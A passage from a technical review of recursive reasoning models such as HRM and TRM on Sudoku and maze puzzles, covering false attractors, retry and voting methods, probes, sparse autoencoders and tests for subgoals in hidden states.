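4&3&2&1
\end{array}
\qquad\qquad
\begin{array}{cc|cc}
2&1&3&4\\
3&4&1&2\\
\hline
2&1&4&3\\
4&3&2&1
\end{array}
$$

In the faulty grid, no row or box repeats a digit, but the first column has two 2s and the second has two 1s, so the conflict count is 2. Correcting the top-left cell from 2 to 1 repairs the first column, but it puts two 1s in both the top row and the top-left box. The second column still has two 1s, so the count rises to 3. Correcting the cell to the right of the top-left one from 1 to 2 then brings the count down to 0.

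Each of the 16 cells could take three other digits, and all 48 of these changes raise the count. A solver that changed one cell at a time and accepted only improvements would never leave this wrong grid. The grid is a local minimum of the count, but a shallow one, because accepting one change that raises the count is enough to escape it.

Ren and Liu found a similar shape around HRM's false attractor. When they decoded states along the straight line from the false point to the correct one, the conflict count rose slightly before it fell to 0. They say it would be "premature" to claim that HRM minimises this count.

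That caution is justified, first because the count ignores the clues, so it is 0 for any legal grid, not just the solution. In the small example, swapping the 2 and the 1 in the third row would also bring the count to 0, even if those two digits were clues. HRM can also change many cells in one update. Swapping both digits of the top row at once takes the count from 2 to 0, so a grid that traps a solver that changes one cell at a time may not trap HRM. A better test would measure how often an update lowers the count across many ordinary runs.

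Some systems use a score of this kind explicitly. *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026) counts duplicate digits over the same 27 units and searches for a better grid by changing one cell at a time. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) collects several candidate answers from a recursive model and keeps the one with the lowest score, where a lower score means a better fit to the task. The designers supplied the score in both systems, whereas HRM would have had to learn something like it from solved puzzles.

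### What HRM gains from more attempts

If HRM fails because it lands at the wrong point, a slightly different run might land at the right one. Ren and Liu found that disturbing the hidden state directly usually made HRM unstable, so they varied the puzzle and the weights instead.

To vary the puzzle, they relabelled the digits. Swapping the 1s and 7s, for example, gives a puzzle with the same logic, but HRM processes it as a new one because it represents each digit by its own learned vector. They made nine such copies of each Sudoku, ran HRM on them and changed the digits of the answers back. To vary the weights, they ran the same puzzle through ten checkpoints from the second half of a single training run, about 1,000 training steps apart.

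The final answer comes from a majority vote among the runs that the halting head stopped within the segment limit. The other runs count as failures. The method therefore both multiplies the attempts and uses HRM's own estimate of correctness to discard many of the bad ones.

These are the exact accuracies on Sudoku-Extreme, with and without the easier training puzzles that Ren and Liu added to make HRM more stable:

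| | Usual training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Vote over ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both votes combined | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu call the full combination Augmented HRM. If it runs every checkpoint on every version of a puzzle, it makes about 100 attempts where ordinary HRM makes one.

The gains are large but much smaller than pure luck would produce. If each attempt had an independent 55% chance of success, at least one of nine attempts would succeed on more than 99.9% of puzzles. Voting over relabelled puzzles solved 73.2%, leaving about 60% of the original failures unsolved. Some of those may be puzzles where a correct run didn't halt or was outvoted. Still, whether HRM solves a Sudoku seems to depend heavily on the puzzle itself and only partly on which relabelled version it receives.

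The result was similar for the ten checkpoints. Voting among them gained 9.2 points, so they succeed on somewhat different puzzles even though they are successive stages of one network. But four fifths of the failures remained after the vote.

On mazes, the ranking of the two methods is reversed. Voting over checkpoints raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while relabelling, which here means swapping the start and the goal, raised it only to 76.7%. Together they raised it to 93.3%. The small gain from relabelling isn't surprising, because swapping the ends provides only one extra version of each maze and may lead HRM to an equally short route that the strict scoring rejects.

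The large gain from the checkpoints is harder to explain with Ren and Liu's account. False attractors are rarer on mazes than on Sudoku, yet voting over checkpoints helped almost twice as much on mazes. Repeated attempts can evidently help for reasons other than escaping a false attractor, so the gains on Sudoku don't by themselves show that HRM was in one.

### What "guess" can mean

HRM can't be guessing in the sense of filling cells at random. A Sudoku with 25 clues has 56 empty cells, which can be filled in about $10^{53}$ ways. Even a solver that got each empty cell right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 0.3% of such puzzles. HRM solves more than half of the test set, so its digits must fit together.

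"Guess" therefore has to mean a proposed grid that the network builds from the clues without having established every digit. Building it may take a lot of computation, and the grid may respect most of the rules. It is still a guess because it can be wrong as a whole, in which case the model has to move to a different grid.

In this sense of the word, the benefit of retrying is weaker evidence of guessing than Ren and Liu suggest. Programs that search systematically can gain a great deal from extra attempts, although Ren and Liu argue that someone who deliberates gains little. Take a backtracking program that chooses at random which cell to try first. Suppose half of its possible first choices lead to the solution in 10 steps, and the other half lead into a part of the search that takes a million. Without restarts, the program needs about 500,000 steps on average. If it gives up after 10 steps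 and starts again with a new random choice, it needs about 20, even though every attempt is a strict logical search.

Davis and colleagues' solver for these puzzles guesses a digit when deduction stalls. By default, it returns to the original puzzle whenever it reaches a contradiction. They compared this with backtracking, which goes back only to an earlier decision. In the better of two versions of their model, no form of backtracking was more accurate than starting over. In the other, one form was 0.2 percentage points more accurate but returned ten wrong answers instead of five. So a model that discards all its work after a failure could still be searching, and starting over can even be a sensible way to search.

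Retrying also helps methods that neither search nor guess in any ordinary sense. *A Warm Restart Strategy for Solving Sudoku by Sparse Optimization Methods* (2015) treats the puzzle as a numerical optimisation problem. When the answer is wrong, the method deletes the wrong digits, treats the rest as a new puzzle and solves it again. Later rounds solve some Sudokus that the first attempt gets wrong.

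Recursive models don't always need many attempts. The two-state model of Shakhvalieva and colleagues solves 98.4% of the Sudokus in a single run, more than Augmented HRM solves with voting. The comparison is uneven, because they trained their model on far more puzzles than HRM's usual 1,000. Still, the result suggests that HRM depends on retries because of how well it learned the task, not necessarily because of a limit on what repeated updates can do.

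### Adding noise to TRM

Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, added random noise to TRM's low-level state before every segment, so that runs that would normally be identical differ. They run many noisy copies on each puzzle and keep the answer that the halting head rates highest. The weights don't change, so the trained network was already capable of solving any extra puzzles this method solves.

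The first test used a puzzle that TRM had failed to solve, taken from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles that includes Sudoku. Of 100 runs with added noise, 92 stayed in the same part of the state space as the original run and failed. The other 8 left it and found the solution. This fits the idea that the model gets trapped and that noise can occasionally free it, but it is a single selected case.

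Over their whole set of validation puzzles from this collection, the way of choosing among 100 runs made a large difference:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A run picked at random | 80.0% |
| The most frequent answer | 86.2% |
| The run that the halting head rates highest | 94.6% |
| Any correct run counts | 96.0% |

The noise made the runs differ without making a typical run any better, and the halting head then picked the good ones. On Sudoku-Extreme, Sghaier and colleagues raised TRM's accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% this way, and at least one of the 100 runs was correct on 99.06% of the puzzles. If the models guess, then much of the success of these methods comes from checking the guesses.

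A run's speed also helps indicate whether its answer is right. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) ran 12 TRM-type chains in parallel on each puzzle. When one of them halted at the first step, 99.2% of the answers were right, compared with 78% when the chains needed eight or more steps. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) uses the halting head's estimates during the runs to shift weight towards the more promising noisy ones, which turns separate attempts into a guided search. The method built around TRM does this searching, so it isn't evidence that TRM searches on its own.

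On mazes, the halting head is poor at choosing among runs. At least one of 100 noisy runs matched the stored route on 95.7% of the mazes, but the run the halting head chose was right on only 84.5%, barely above ordinary TRM's 83.8%. Choosing the most frequent answer did better, at 87.0%. Part of the shortfall again comes from scoring only the stored route as correct, since ordinary TRM reaches 90.8% when any shortest route counts.

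Two more results support Ren and Liu's idea that the early part of a run largely determines where it ends. With 25 runs per puzzle, adding noise only at the start gave 89.6% on the validation puzzles, close to the 91.8% from adding it before every segment. Adding it only in the second half gave 85.6%. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, starting an ordinary TRM from random states and taking a vote over 20 runs raised its Sudoku accuracy from 83.6% to 91.2%.

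Randomness in the output doesn't have this effect. Both papers report almost no benefit from choosing symbols at random according to the output layer's probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest. This makes sense if each guess is a whole grid whose cells agree with one another. The output layer treats each cell separately, so random choices there break that agreement. When the hidden state changes, the network can still turn it into another grid whose cells agree.

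*Generative Recursive Reasoning* goes further by building randomness into training. Its model, GRAM, adds noise to the high-level state at every high-level update, and learns both how much to add and in which direction to push the state. One run solves 86.6% of the Sudokus, and a vote over 20 runs solves 96.1%. An ordinary TRM that uses nearly the same amount of computation in one long run solves 92.1%. A version of GRAM with undirected noise still scored 96.0% on Sudoku, so GRAM gains there from trying different routes even if nothing steers it towards better ones. The learned direction did matter on a chess-queen puzzle with several valid solutions, where accuracy fell from 100% to 62.1% without it.

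### How many failures are traps?

A noisy run might succeed because it escaped from a false attractor, or because it happened to be faster than the original run. Giving the failed run more time without adding noise can separate these explanations. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) tested this with the MLP version of TRM on 1,000 randomly chosen test Sudokus. TRM failed on 141 of them in its usual 16 segments. When Illouz let those runs continue for up to 16 further blocks of 16 segments, 104 (73.8%) reached the solution.

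Permanent traps can therefore explain at most 26.2% of TRM's failures on Sudoku. This agrees with *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, where about two thirds of the failures on harder Sudokus were runs that needed more time. Temporary traps remain possible, and Ren and Liu's account includes them, but a run that eventually solves the puzzle did not simply stay at the first fixed point it reached. Extra time helps much less on the other puzzle types. It recovered only 15.6% of the failures on Pencil Puzzle Bench, so permanent traps could be far more common there.

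Illouz then tested what keeps the remaining runs from succeeding. Before each new block of 16 segments, one of the two states received fresh random vectors in all the blank cells. The comparison covers both continuing a failed run and starting again from the beginning:

| Before each new block | Failed Sudokus solved after 16 blocks |
|---|---|
| Continue with both states unchanged | 74% |
| Continue with a new low-level state | 74% |
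| Continue with a new high-level state | 89% |
| Start again with a new high-level state | 88% |

Replacing the low-level state did almost nothing, because TRM soon recomputes it from the puzzle and the high-level state. Replacing the high-level state, which contains the draft answer, rescued more than half of the runs that extra time alone could not. About half of this benefit remained when Illouz used the usual starting vectors instead of random ones, so erasing the wrong draft helps even without randomness. This is good evidence that in a minority of failures the wrong answer itself keeps the run stuck, much as Ren and Liu describe.

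The halting head rejected 140 of the 141 wrong answers and none of the 859 correct ones, so only the rejected puzzles need another attempt. Restarting each of these up to 64 times raised TRM's accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4% and took about twice the computation of a normal run. The halting head's accuracy also means that the high-level state of a failed run contains clear signs that its answer is wrong.

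### Guessing and refinement compared

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang reach a different conclusion from Ren and Liu. They describe HRM as carrying out "constraint-aware iterative refinement", meaning that it keeps a draft solution and improves it while taking account of the rules. They base this on the average improvement over segments, their interventions in the hidden states, and the fact that simple classifiers can detect rule violations in those states.

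The two accounts overlap if "guess" means a structured proposal, since a network could produce a candidate grid and then refine it. They still differ on several points that experiments can test.

Illouz found that restarting failed runs with a random high-level state solved 88% of them, while continuing from the existing draft solved 74%. If HRM and TRM refine their drafts, a late draft should be a better starting point than none. The result therefore counts against refinement as an account of the failures, but not against search, which can also do better by starting over. For runs that are going well, the evidence favours refinement. Several of HRM's quick solutions gained accuracy in every segment, and moving a late high-level state to an early segment of the same puzzle slightly improved the average result.

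Failed runs of both HRM and TRM mostly keep moving, within what Sghaier and colleagues describe as a limited region, and the six failed HRM runs with published accuracies gained little overall. This pattern fits neither Ren and Liu's account, which predicts that the state settles at a wrong grid, nor steady refinement, which predicts that a failed run at least finishes with fewer mistakes than it began with.

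Relabelling the digits also changes HRM's outcome on many puzzles. A solver that worked purely from the constraints would do equally well whatever the digits were called, so this suggests that HRM's proposals depend partly on learned habits tied to particular digits. But relabelling also changes the numbers that enter the network in every cell. If HRM starts near a boundary between two outcomes, that could be enough to change the result even if it applies the rules the same way each time.

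If the models search through possibilities, they should also take longer on puzzles where a search program has to backtrack from more dead ends, while a lucky guess could come early on any puzzle. Park and Rusch tested this on 42,023 Sudokus with two related models, FPRM and QRR, which stop when their states settle. The rank correlation between stopping time and the search program's number of backtracks was 0.20 for FPRM and 0.37 for QRR, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. The number of empty cells predicted stopping time about equally well. So these models tend to take longer on harder puzzles, but the relationship is weak, and we can't tell from these results whether dead ends are the cause.

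GRAM shows most directly how a model can propose a solution and then correct it. One version was trained to produce complete Sudoku grids without clues. In the one run whose decoded grids were published, it fills the whole board at the first step, with some digits in conflict, and then corrects those digits in place. Of the boards it produces, 99.05% obey all the rules, and none of 100,000 samples was a repeat. A diffusion model five times its size, which fills in the cells gradually, produced valid boards 79.18% of the time. Without clues, many boards are valid, so GRAM can repair whichever one it proposes first. A Sudoku with clues has only one solution, and a first proposal far from it may need so many changes that local corrections never reach it.

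## Do the models represent constraints, paths or subgoals, and do they use them?

A model that repairs a draft needs some information about where the draft is wrong. Decoded grids show only digits, so researchers look for other facts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a hidden state whether a chosen fact is true.

### How to train a probe

Suppose the fact is "this cell's digit appears more than once in its row". Training a probe for it takes four steps:

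1. Run the model on many Sudokus and save its hidden state after a given segment.
2. Label each cell 1 if its current digit also appears elsewhere in the row, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict these labels from the cells' vectors.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on cells left out of its training.

For a cell with vector $z$, the probe's estimate is

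$$P(\text{fact is true}) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b).$$

Here $w \cdot z$ multiplies each of the 512 numbers by its weight and adds the results, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The model's own weights don't change.

The probe receives only one cell's vector at a time. If it can detect a repeated digit, that vector must already contain information about the rest of the row, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

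### What probes can read from HRM

Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on both of HRM's states, using 32,400 Sudoku cells for training and 8,100 for testing. For facts about a whole maze, they trained the probes on 800 mazes and tested them on 200 others. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent after the first and last segments.

| Fact | $z_H$, first → last | $z_L$, first → last | Constant guess, last |
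|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: the cell's current digit | 98.5 → 98.9 | 63.6 → 90.9 | about 11 |
| Sudoku: the digit is correct | 71.3 → 82.5 | 67.7 → 83.3 | about 82 |
| Sudoku: the digit repeats in its row | 74.1 → 88.3 | 71.4 → 88.2 | at least 64 |
| Maze: the output has a valid path | 84.6 → 95.7 | 68.3 → 92.1 | about 92 |
| Maze: the output matches the stored route | 85.7 → 77.5 | 76.1 → 75.8 | about 75 |
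| Maze: the cell is on the stored route | 98.2 → 98.8 | 95.7 → 98.9 | below 88 |

The probes for repeats in a column or box scored within about a point of the one for rows.

The last column estimates the majority-class rate, which is the score of a classifier that ignores the state and always gives the more common answer. Rodrigues and Kang don't report these rates, but other results let us estimate most of them. HRM gets 81.8% of Sudoku cells right, so a classifier that called every cell correct would score about 82%. The probes score barely higher, at 82.5% and 83.3%. For mazes, 92.4% of HRM's outputs contain a valid path, so always guessing "valid" would score about 92%. The $z_L$ probe's 92.1% is no better than that, and the $z_H$ probe's 95.7% is about three points better. With only 200 test mazes, the score from constant guessing would vary by about two points between samples.

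For rule violations, always answering "no repeat" would be correct for at least 64% of cells. When a digit repeats in a row, at most one of its copies can be correct, so at least half the cells involved in repeats must be wrong. About 18% of all cells are wrong, so at most 36% can be involved in repeats. The true rate is harder to estimate. It could be much higher than 64%, because solved grids have no repeats and a wrong digit doesn't always duplicate another in its row. An accuracy of 88% could therefore be much better than always answering "no repeat", or no better at all.

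Changes in the majority-class rate also affect how the probes' scores change over a run. When a probe on $z_H$ predicts whether HRM's output contains a valid maze path, its accuracy rises from 84.6% to 95.7%. But only 24.7% of outputs contain a valid path after the first segment, so always answering "not valid" would score about 75% at that point. The probe's lead over a constant guess shrinks from about nine points to three, so its rising accuracy doesn't support Rodrigues and Kang's conclusion that facts about the developing solution become easier to read as HRM works.

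Two probe results are clearly better than a constant guess. By the end of a run, a probe on $z_L$ can read a cell's current digit with 90.9% accuracy, whereas always guessing the same digit would be right for little more than a ninth of the cells at best. HRM's low-level state therefore contains most of the draft, although decoding $z_L$ through the output layer could miss it. A probe on $z_L$ can also tell with 98.9% accuracy whether a cell belongs to the stored maze route, which supports the suggestion from the donor swaps that $z_L$ carries a route. Probes can also read both the digit and the route from $z_H$, as expected, since the output layer reads that state.

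The violation probes seem to detect one shared signal that something is wrong with a cell, rather than which rule it breaks. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The directions for row, column and box repeats had average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and the direction for a correct digit pointed partly the opposite way. So even if the probes do well, they may not show that HRM represents the three kinds of rule separately. Some of the signal may also concern the whole puzzle, since solved and failed runs have quite different states. Training and testing the probes only on failed puzzles would remove that difference.

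### Why a readable fact may have no effect

A hidden state can contain information that the rest of the computation doesn't use. For example, TRM's halting head predicts from $z_H$ whether the grid is correct, and it rejected nearly all the wrong answers in Illouz's experiment. But its output never goes back into the hidden states, so its accuracy isn't evidence that this information affects what the next update changes.

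To find out whether a fact matters, researchers can remove it from the state and let the model continue. Rodrigues and Kang did this by removing the probe's direction. They scale the weights to a vector of length 1, called $\hat{w}$, and replace the state with

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

The product $z \cdot \hat{w}$ measures how far the state extends along the probe's direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For example, take a state with two numbers, $z = (2, 1)$, and a probe with weights $(3, 4)$. The weights have length 5, so $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and

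$$z \cdot \hat{w} = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2,$$

$$z - 2\hat{w} = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

Before the removal, the probe's weighted sum was $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$. Afterwards it is $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$, and it would be 0 for any other starting state, so the probe's output no longer distinguishes between states. The removal doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to the probe's direction.

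Any change to a state might do some damage, so Rodrigues and Kang also removed random directions. A random direction accounts for 1/512 of a vector's squared length on average, so removing one should do almost no damage. Removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones, and the effect was close to zero on both Sudoku and mazes. So HRM doesn't depend on the particular directions the probes found.

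HRM could still depend on the facts. When Rodrigues and Kang trained Sudoku probes for the same fact with different random seeds, the probes' directions had an average cosine of only about 0.71. Removing one direction would leave about 70% of the length of another, so a second probe might still detect the fact. A stricter method, iterative null-space projection, trains a new probe after each removal until no probe succeeds. HRM may also restore the removed information by comparing the digits again at the next update.

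### A network where changing the directions works

Tests of this kind can succeed on Sudoku. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies an ordinary eight-layer Transformer that learned to write out solving steps one by one. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 probes on it, one for each combination of a digit with a row, column or box, to detect whether the digit was already there. The probes were always right in the middle layers.

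They then edited the state instead of deleting part of it. For a digit that the model was about to place, they changed the three relevant directions to indicate that it already appeared in the cell's row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. When they edited around the middle of the network, about three quarters of the new predictions were still legal moves, so the edit had not simply scrambled the state. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, but another experiment has a good control. The last layer contains neurons that activate when only one digit is possible in a cell. Suppressing the neurons for one such cell lowered the correct digit's probability by 0.59 and barely changed the score of another forced digit on the same board.

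Despite this contrast, HRM may still have a similar representation. Information about which digits a row already contains is useful for choosing the next one, whereas the HRM violation probes looked for mistakes in a completed draft. Training the same 243 probes on HRM would be worthwhile. The two groups also intervened differently, and the donor swaps on mazes showed that false information can reveal a dependence that deletion misses. One could edit a correct Sudoku cell's vector to indicate a repeated digit and see whether HRM then changes that digit.

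### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A probe can find only facts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features from a large learned set, with only a few features active at a time. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which uses the method on language models, describes the standard version. For a state $h$, it computes the feature activities $a$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

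$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces

$$\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $\lVert a \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises extra features. The hope is that each feature will then correspond to something recognisable, such as a repeated digit in a box.

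Rodrigues and Kang trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on HRM's states. No feature corresponded clearly to a single Sudoku fact. The strongest correlation was 0.41, between one feature and box violations, but that feature also had a correlation of 0.40 with another label. They counted a feature as specialised only if its best correlation was more than twice its next best, which is hard to achieve here because row, column and box violations tend to occur together.

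They also tested what the features do by encoding the state, setting 50 features to zero, decoding the result and letting HRM continue from there. If HRM relied mostly on a few features, removing the 50 most active should have done much more damage than removing 50 at random. The figures are changes in percentage points compared with an undisturbed run.

| Model and measure | 50 most active removed | 50 random removed |
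|---|---|---|
| HRM, Sudoku cell accuracy | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| HRM, valid maze paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 cell colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| HRM retrained with the one-step gradient, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| HRM retrained with a longer gradient, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant.

The last two rows come from a control experiment that tested whether HRM's gradient shortcut prevents it from developing distinct features. Rodrigues and Kang trained two new models from scratch on the same data, one with the shortcut and one with backpropagation through time, which sends the gradient through every update within a segment. The intervention impaired the second model far more, but the most active features still mattered no more than random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is distributed across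 its hidden state and that the gradient shortcut does not cause this.

Reconstruction error is a simpler explanation for the figures. An autoencoder never reconstructs a state perfectly, so passing a state through it changes the state even if no features are removed. Rodrigues and Kang compared their results with undisturbed runs, not with runs where the state passed through the autoencoder with every feature kept. The harm they measured therefore includes the effect of reconstruction error.

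This error could account for most of the loss, judging by how rarely most features were active. In the Sudoku autoencoder, 704 of the 2,048 features were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random 50 would include only about six that were active more often. It would be surprising if removing a random 50 did as much damage as removing the 50 most active features, unless most of the damage came from the step that both tests share. The near-identical losses of 29.64 and 29.63 points fit this explanation, as do the near-identical gains on ARC-AGI-2. The retrained model's states may be harder to reconstruct, or the model may be more sensitive to errors in them.

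On Sudoku, removing the 32 most active features lowered performance by 12.12 points, but removing the top 50 lowered it by only 3.63, which is hard to explain if the drop depends mainly on what the removed features contained. Removing the 16 most active features did lower performance significantly more than removing 16 random ones, by 3.08 points against 2.13. A run with the autoencoder in place and no features removed would show how much of each drop comes from the autoencoder itself.

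### Active features and influential features

Ranking features by activity may also select ones that have little effect on the digit scores. Suppose one feature has an activity of 10 and each unit of activity changes a digit's score by 0.01, while another has an activity of 1 and each unit changes the score by 2. Removing the first changes the score by 0.1, and removing the second changes it by 2. A very active feature might just describe something that all the states have in common.

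Evidence from other models makes this a serious objection. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that when language models reason in hidden states, those states often influence the answer through a few directions to which the loss is especially sensitive. HRM could have a similarly small set of influential features that doesn't include its most active ones. Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that activity may be the wrong way to rank features, and suggest using their estimated effect on the output instead. Their experiment is evidence against one way of choosing 50 features, but it doesn't rule out that some other small set matters.

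Miyanishi and Morimura ranked features by their effect on the output rather than by their activity. They trained separate autoencoders on the high-level and low-level states of HRM and TRM, then removed one feature at a time and measured how the output changed. In HRM, they found a maze feature whose removal mainly affects one pair of corridors, and a Sudoku feature whose removal mainly affects one pair of 3×3 boxes. These features affect the output and seem tied to particular parts of the puzzle, which is more than the activity ranking showed.

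But these are the clearest examples out of thousands of features. Many other influential features had effects that were spread out or matched the corridors and boxes poorly. Among that many features, a few will look localised to some pair of boxes by chance. Identifying each feature's boxes on one set of puzzles and checking that it affects the same boxes on another set would rule this out. A feature that affects two boxes also does not necessarily represent the rule that each box contains every digit once.

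A broader count by Miyanishi and Morimura found no sign of the Sudoku rules. They took the 30 most influential features in each state and measured how much of the features' effect fell on pairs of cells that share a box, row or column. The shares were close to those expected if the effect were unrelated to the rules, which are 10% for boxes and 7.5% each for rows and columns outside the box. This matches their noise experiment on Sudoku.

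However, the way HRM's updates respond to tiny changes shows that the network's connections reflect part of Sudoku's structure. For the low-level update, about 25% of the influence between different cells ran between cells in the same column, over three times the chance level. But a solver that applied all the rules equally should not favour columns. Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that the structure belongs to the representation as a whole, not to individual features. Alternatively, their autoencoders may have split the relevant information badly, or removing features and adding noise may have been too crude to reveal it.

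They didn't compare their most influential features with random ones, so they didn't complete the test that Rodrigues and Kang began. A combined experiment would rank features by their effect on some puzzles, remove the top 50 on others, and compare the damage with that from removing 50 equally active random features. Sparse autoencoders can be useful for puzzles of this kind. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Spies and colleagues used them on non-recursive Transformers and found maze representations that affect the models' behavior.

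### What would count as a subgoal?

A subgoal is an intermediate result that a solver chooses in advance and then works towards. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes a system with explicit subgoals. For Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, one network proposes future board positions and another tries to reach them. This resembles the division of labour that Wang and colleagues propose for HRM.

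In a maze, a subgoal could be a waypoint, such as a junction that the model selects before it computes the route to it. In a Sudoku, it could be a box to finish first. The order in which parts of the answer appear isn't enough to show that the model has a subgoal, because a box with seven clues will probably be finished before a box with two, whether or not the model selected it as a subgoal.

A test therefore needs to show that the subgoal is readable before the model reaches it, and that changing it changes what the model does next. For Sudoku, the test could go like this:

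1. Run the model on many puzzles and record which box it completes first, after the first few segments.
2. Train a probe to predict that box from hidden states saved before the model completes it.
3. Check that the probe does better than a classifier that has only the clues and the current decoded grid.
4. Edit the state so that the probe indicates a different box, and let the model continue.
5. Check that the model now finishes the new box first more often than it does after a random edit of the same size.

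The third step matters because, without it, the probe might succeed just by counting clues. The benchmark's mazes have many equally short routes, so one could edit the state to indicate a junction on another shortest route and see whether the model switches to that route. If it did, the edit would have redirected the model while keeping its answer correct.

No published study appears to have run such a test on HRM or TRM. The closest results are from the maze probes in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, but their targets are facts about the map or the final route, not what the model will do next. The "junction" target covers any cell with at least two open neighbours, which includes every ordinary corridor cell. Probes for the distance to the start and the goal, which a model might use to trace a route, gave no reliable results.

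The timing of the models' work limits when they could use subgoals. HRM finds a valid route through most mazes within two segments, so any waypoint it used would have to appear within the first few updates. If a model solved Sudoku through a series of subgoals, different features should become active as it finished one part and moved on to the next. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, which applies sparse autoencoders to TRM, instead reports that TRM forms its initial hypotheses early and that its features then settle into roughly repeating patterns that mostly stabilise the answer. This counts against a long sequence of subgoals, but leaves open whether TRM uses one or two at the start.

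### The same test on a Sokoban network

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this form on another small recurrent network, which has 1.29 million parameters and passes its hidden state through three layers, three times before each move. They count a plan as causally represented only if a simple probe can predict future actions from the hidden state and changing that state changes the actions accordingly.

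Researchers trained probes for several aspects of a plan and then edited the model's state along each probe's direction. A probe's F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
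| Direction in which the player will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and using it to edit the network's state often redirected the boxes. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a spot it could never leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided such a dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The network therefore has a plan, in the sense of a stored series of moves, and uses it.

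The next box and the next target are the closest things to subgoals in the table. The next box is fairly readable, more so than the player's own direction, but editing the next box or the next target rarely changed the network's action. The network may still work by choosing one box after another, as the probe results alone might suggest, since the probes may have found the wrong directions to edit. But the low figures show why finding a readable waypoint in HRM would not be enough to establish that the model uses it.

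Later work on a Sokoban network also suggests what to look for in mazes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) found that particular channels of the hidden state store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path fails, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. If HRM built maze routes in a similar way, a probe should be able to identify route cells near the start and the goal before those in the middle. Since a probe on $z_H$ already identifies route cells with 98.2% accuracy after one segment, researchers would have to look for this order in the individual updates of the first segment.
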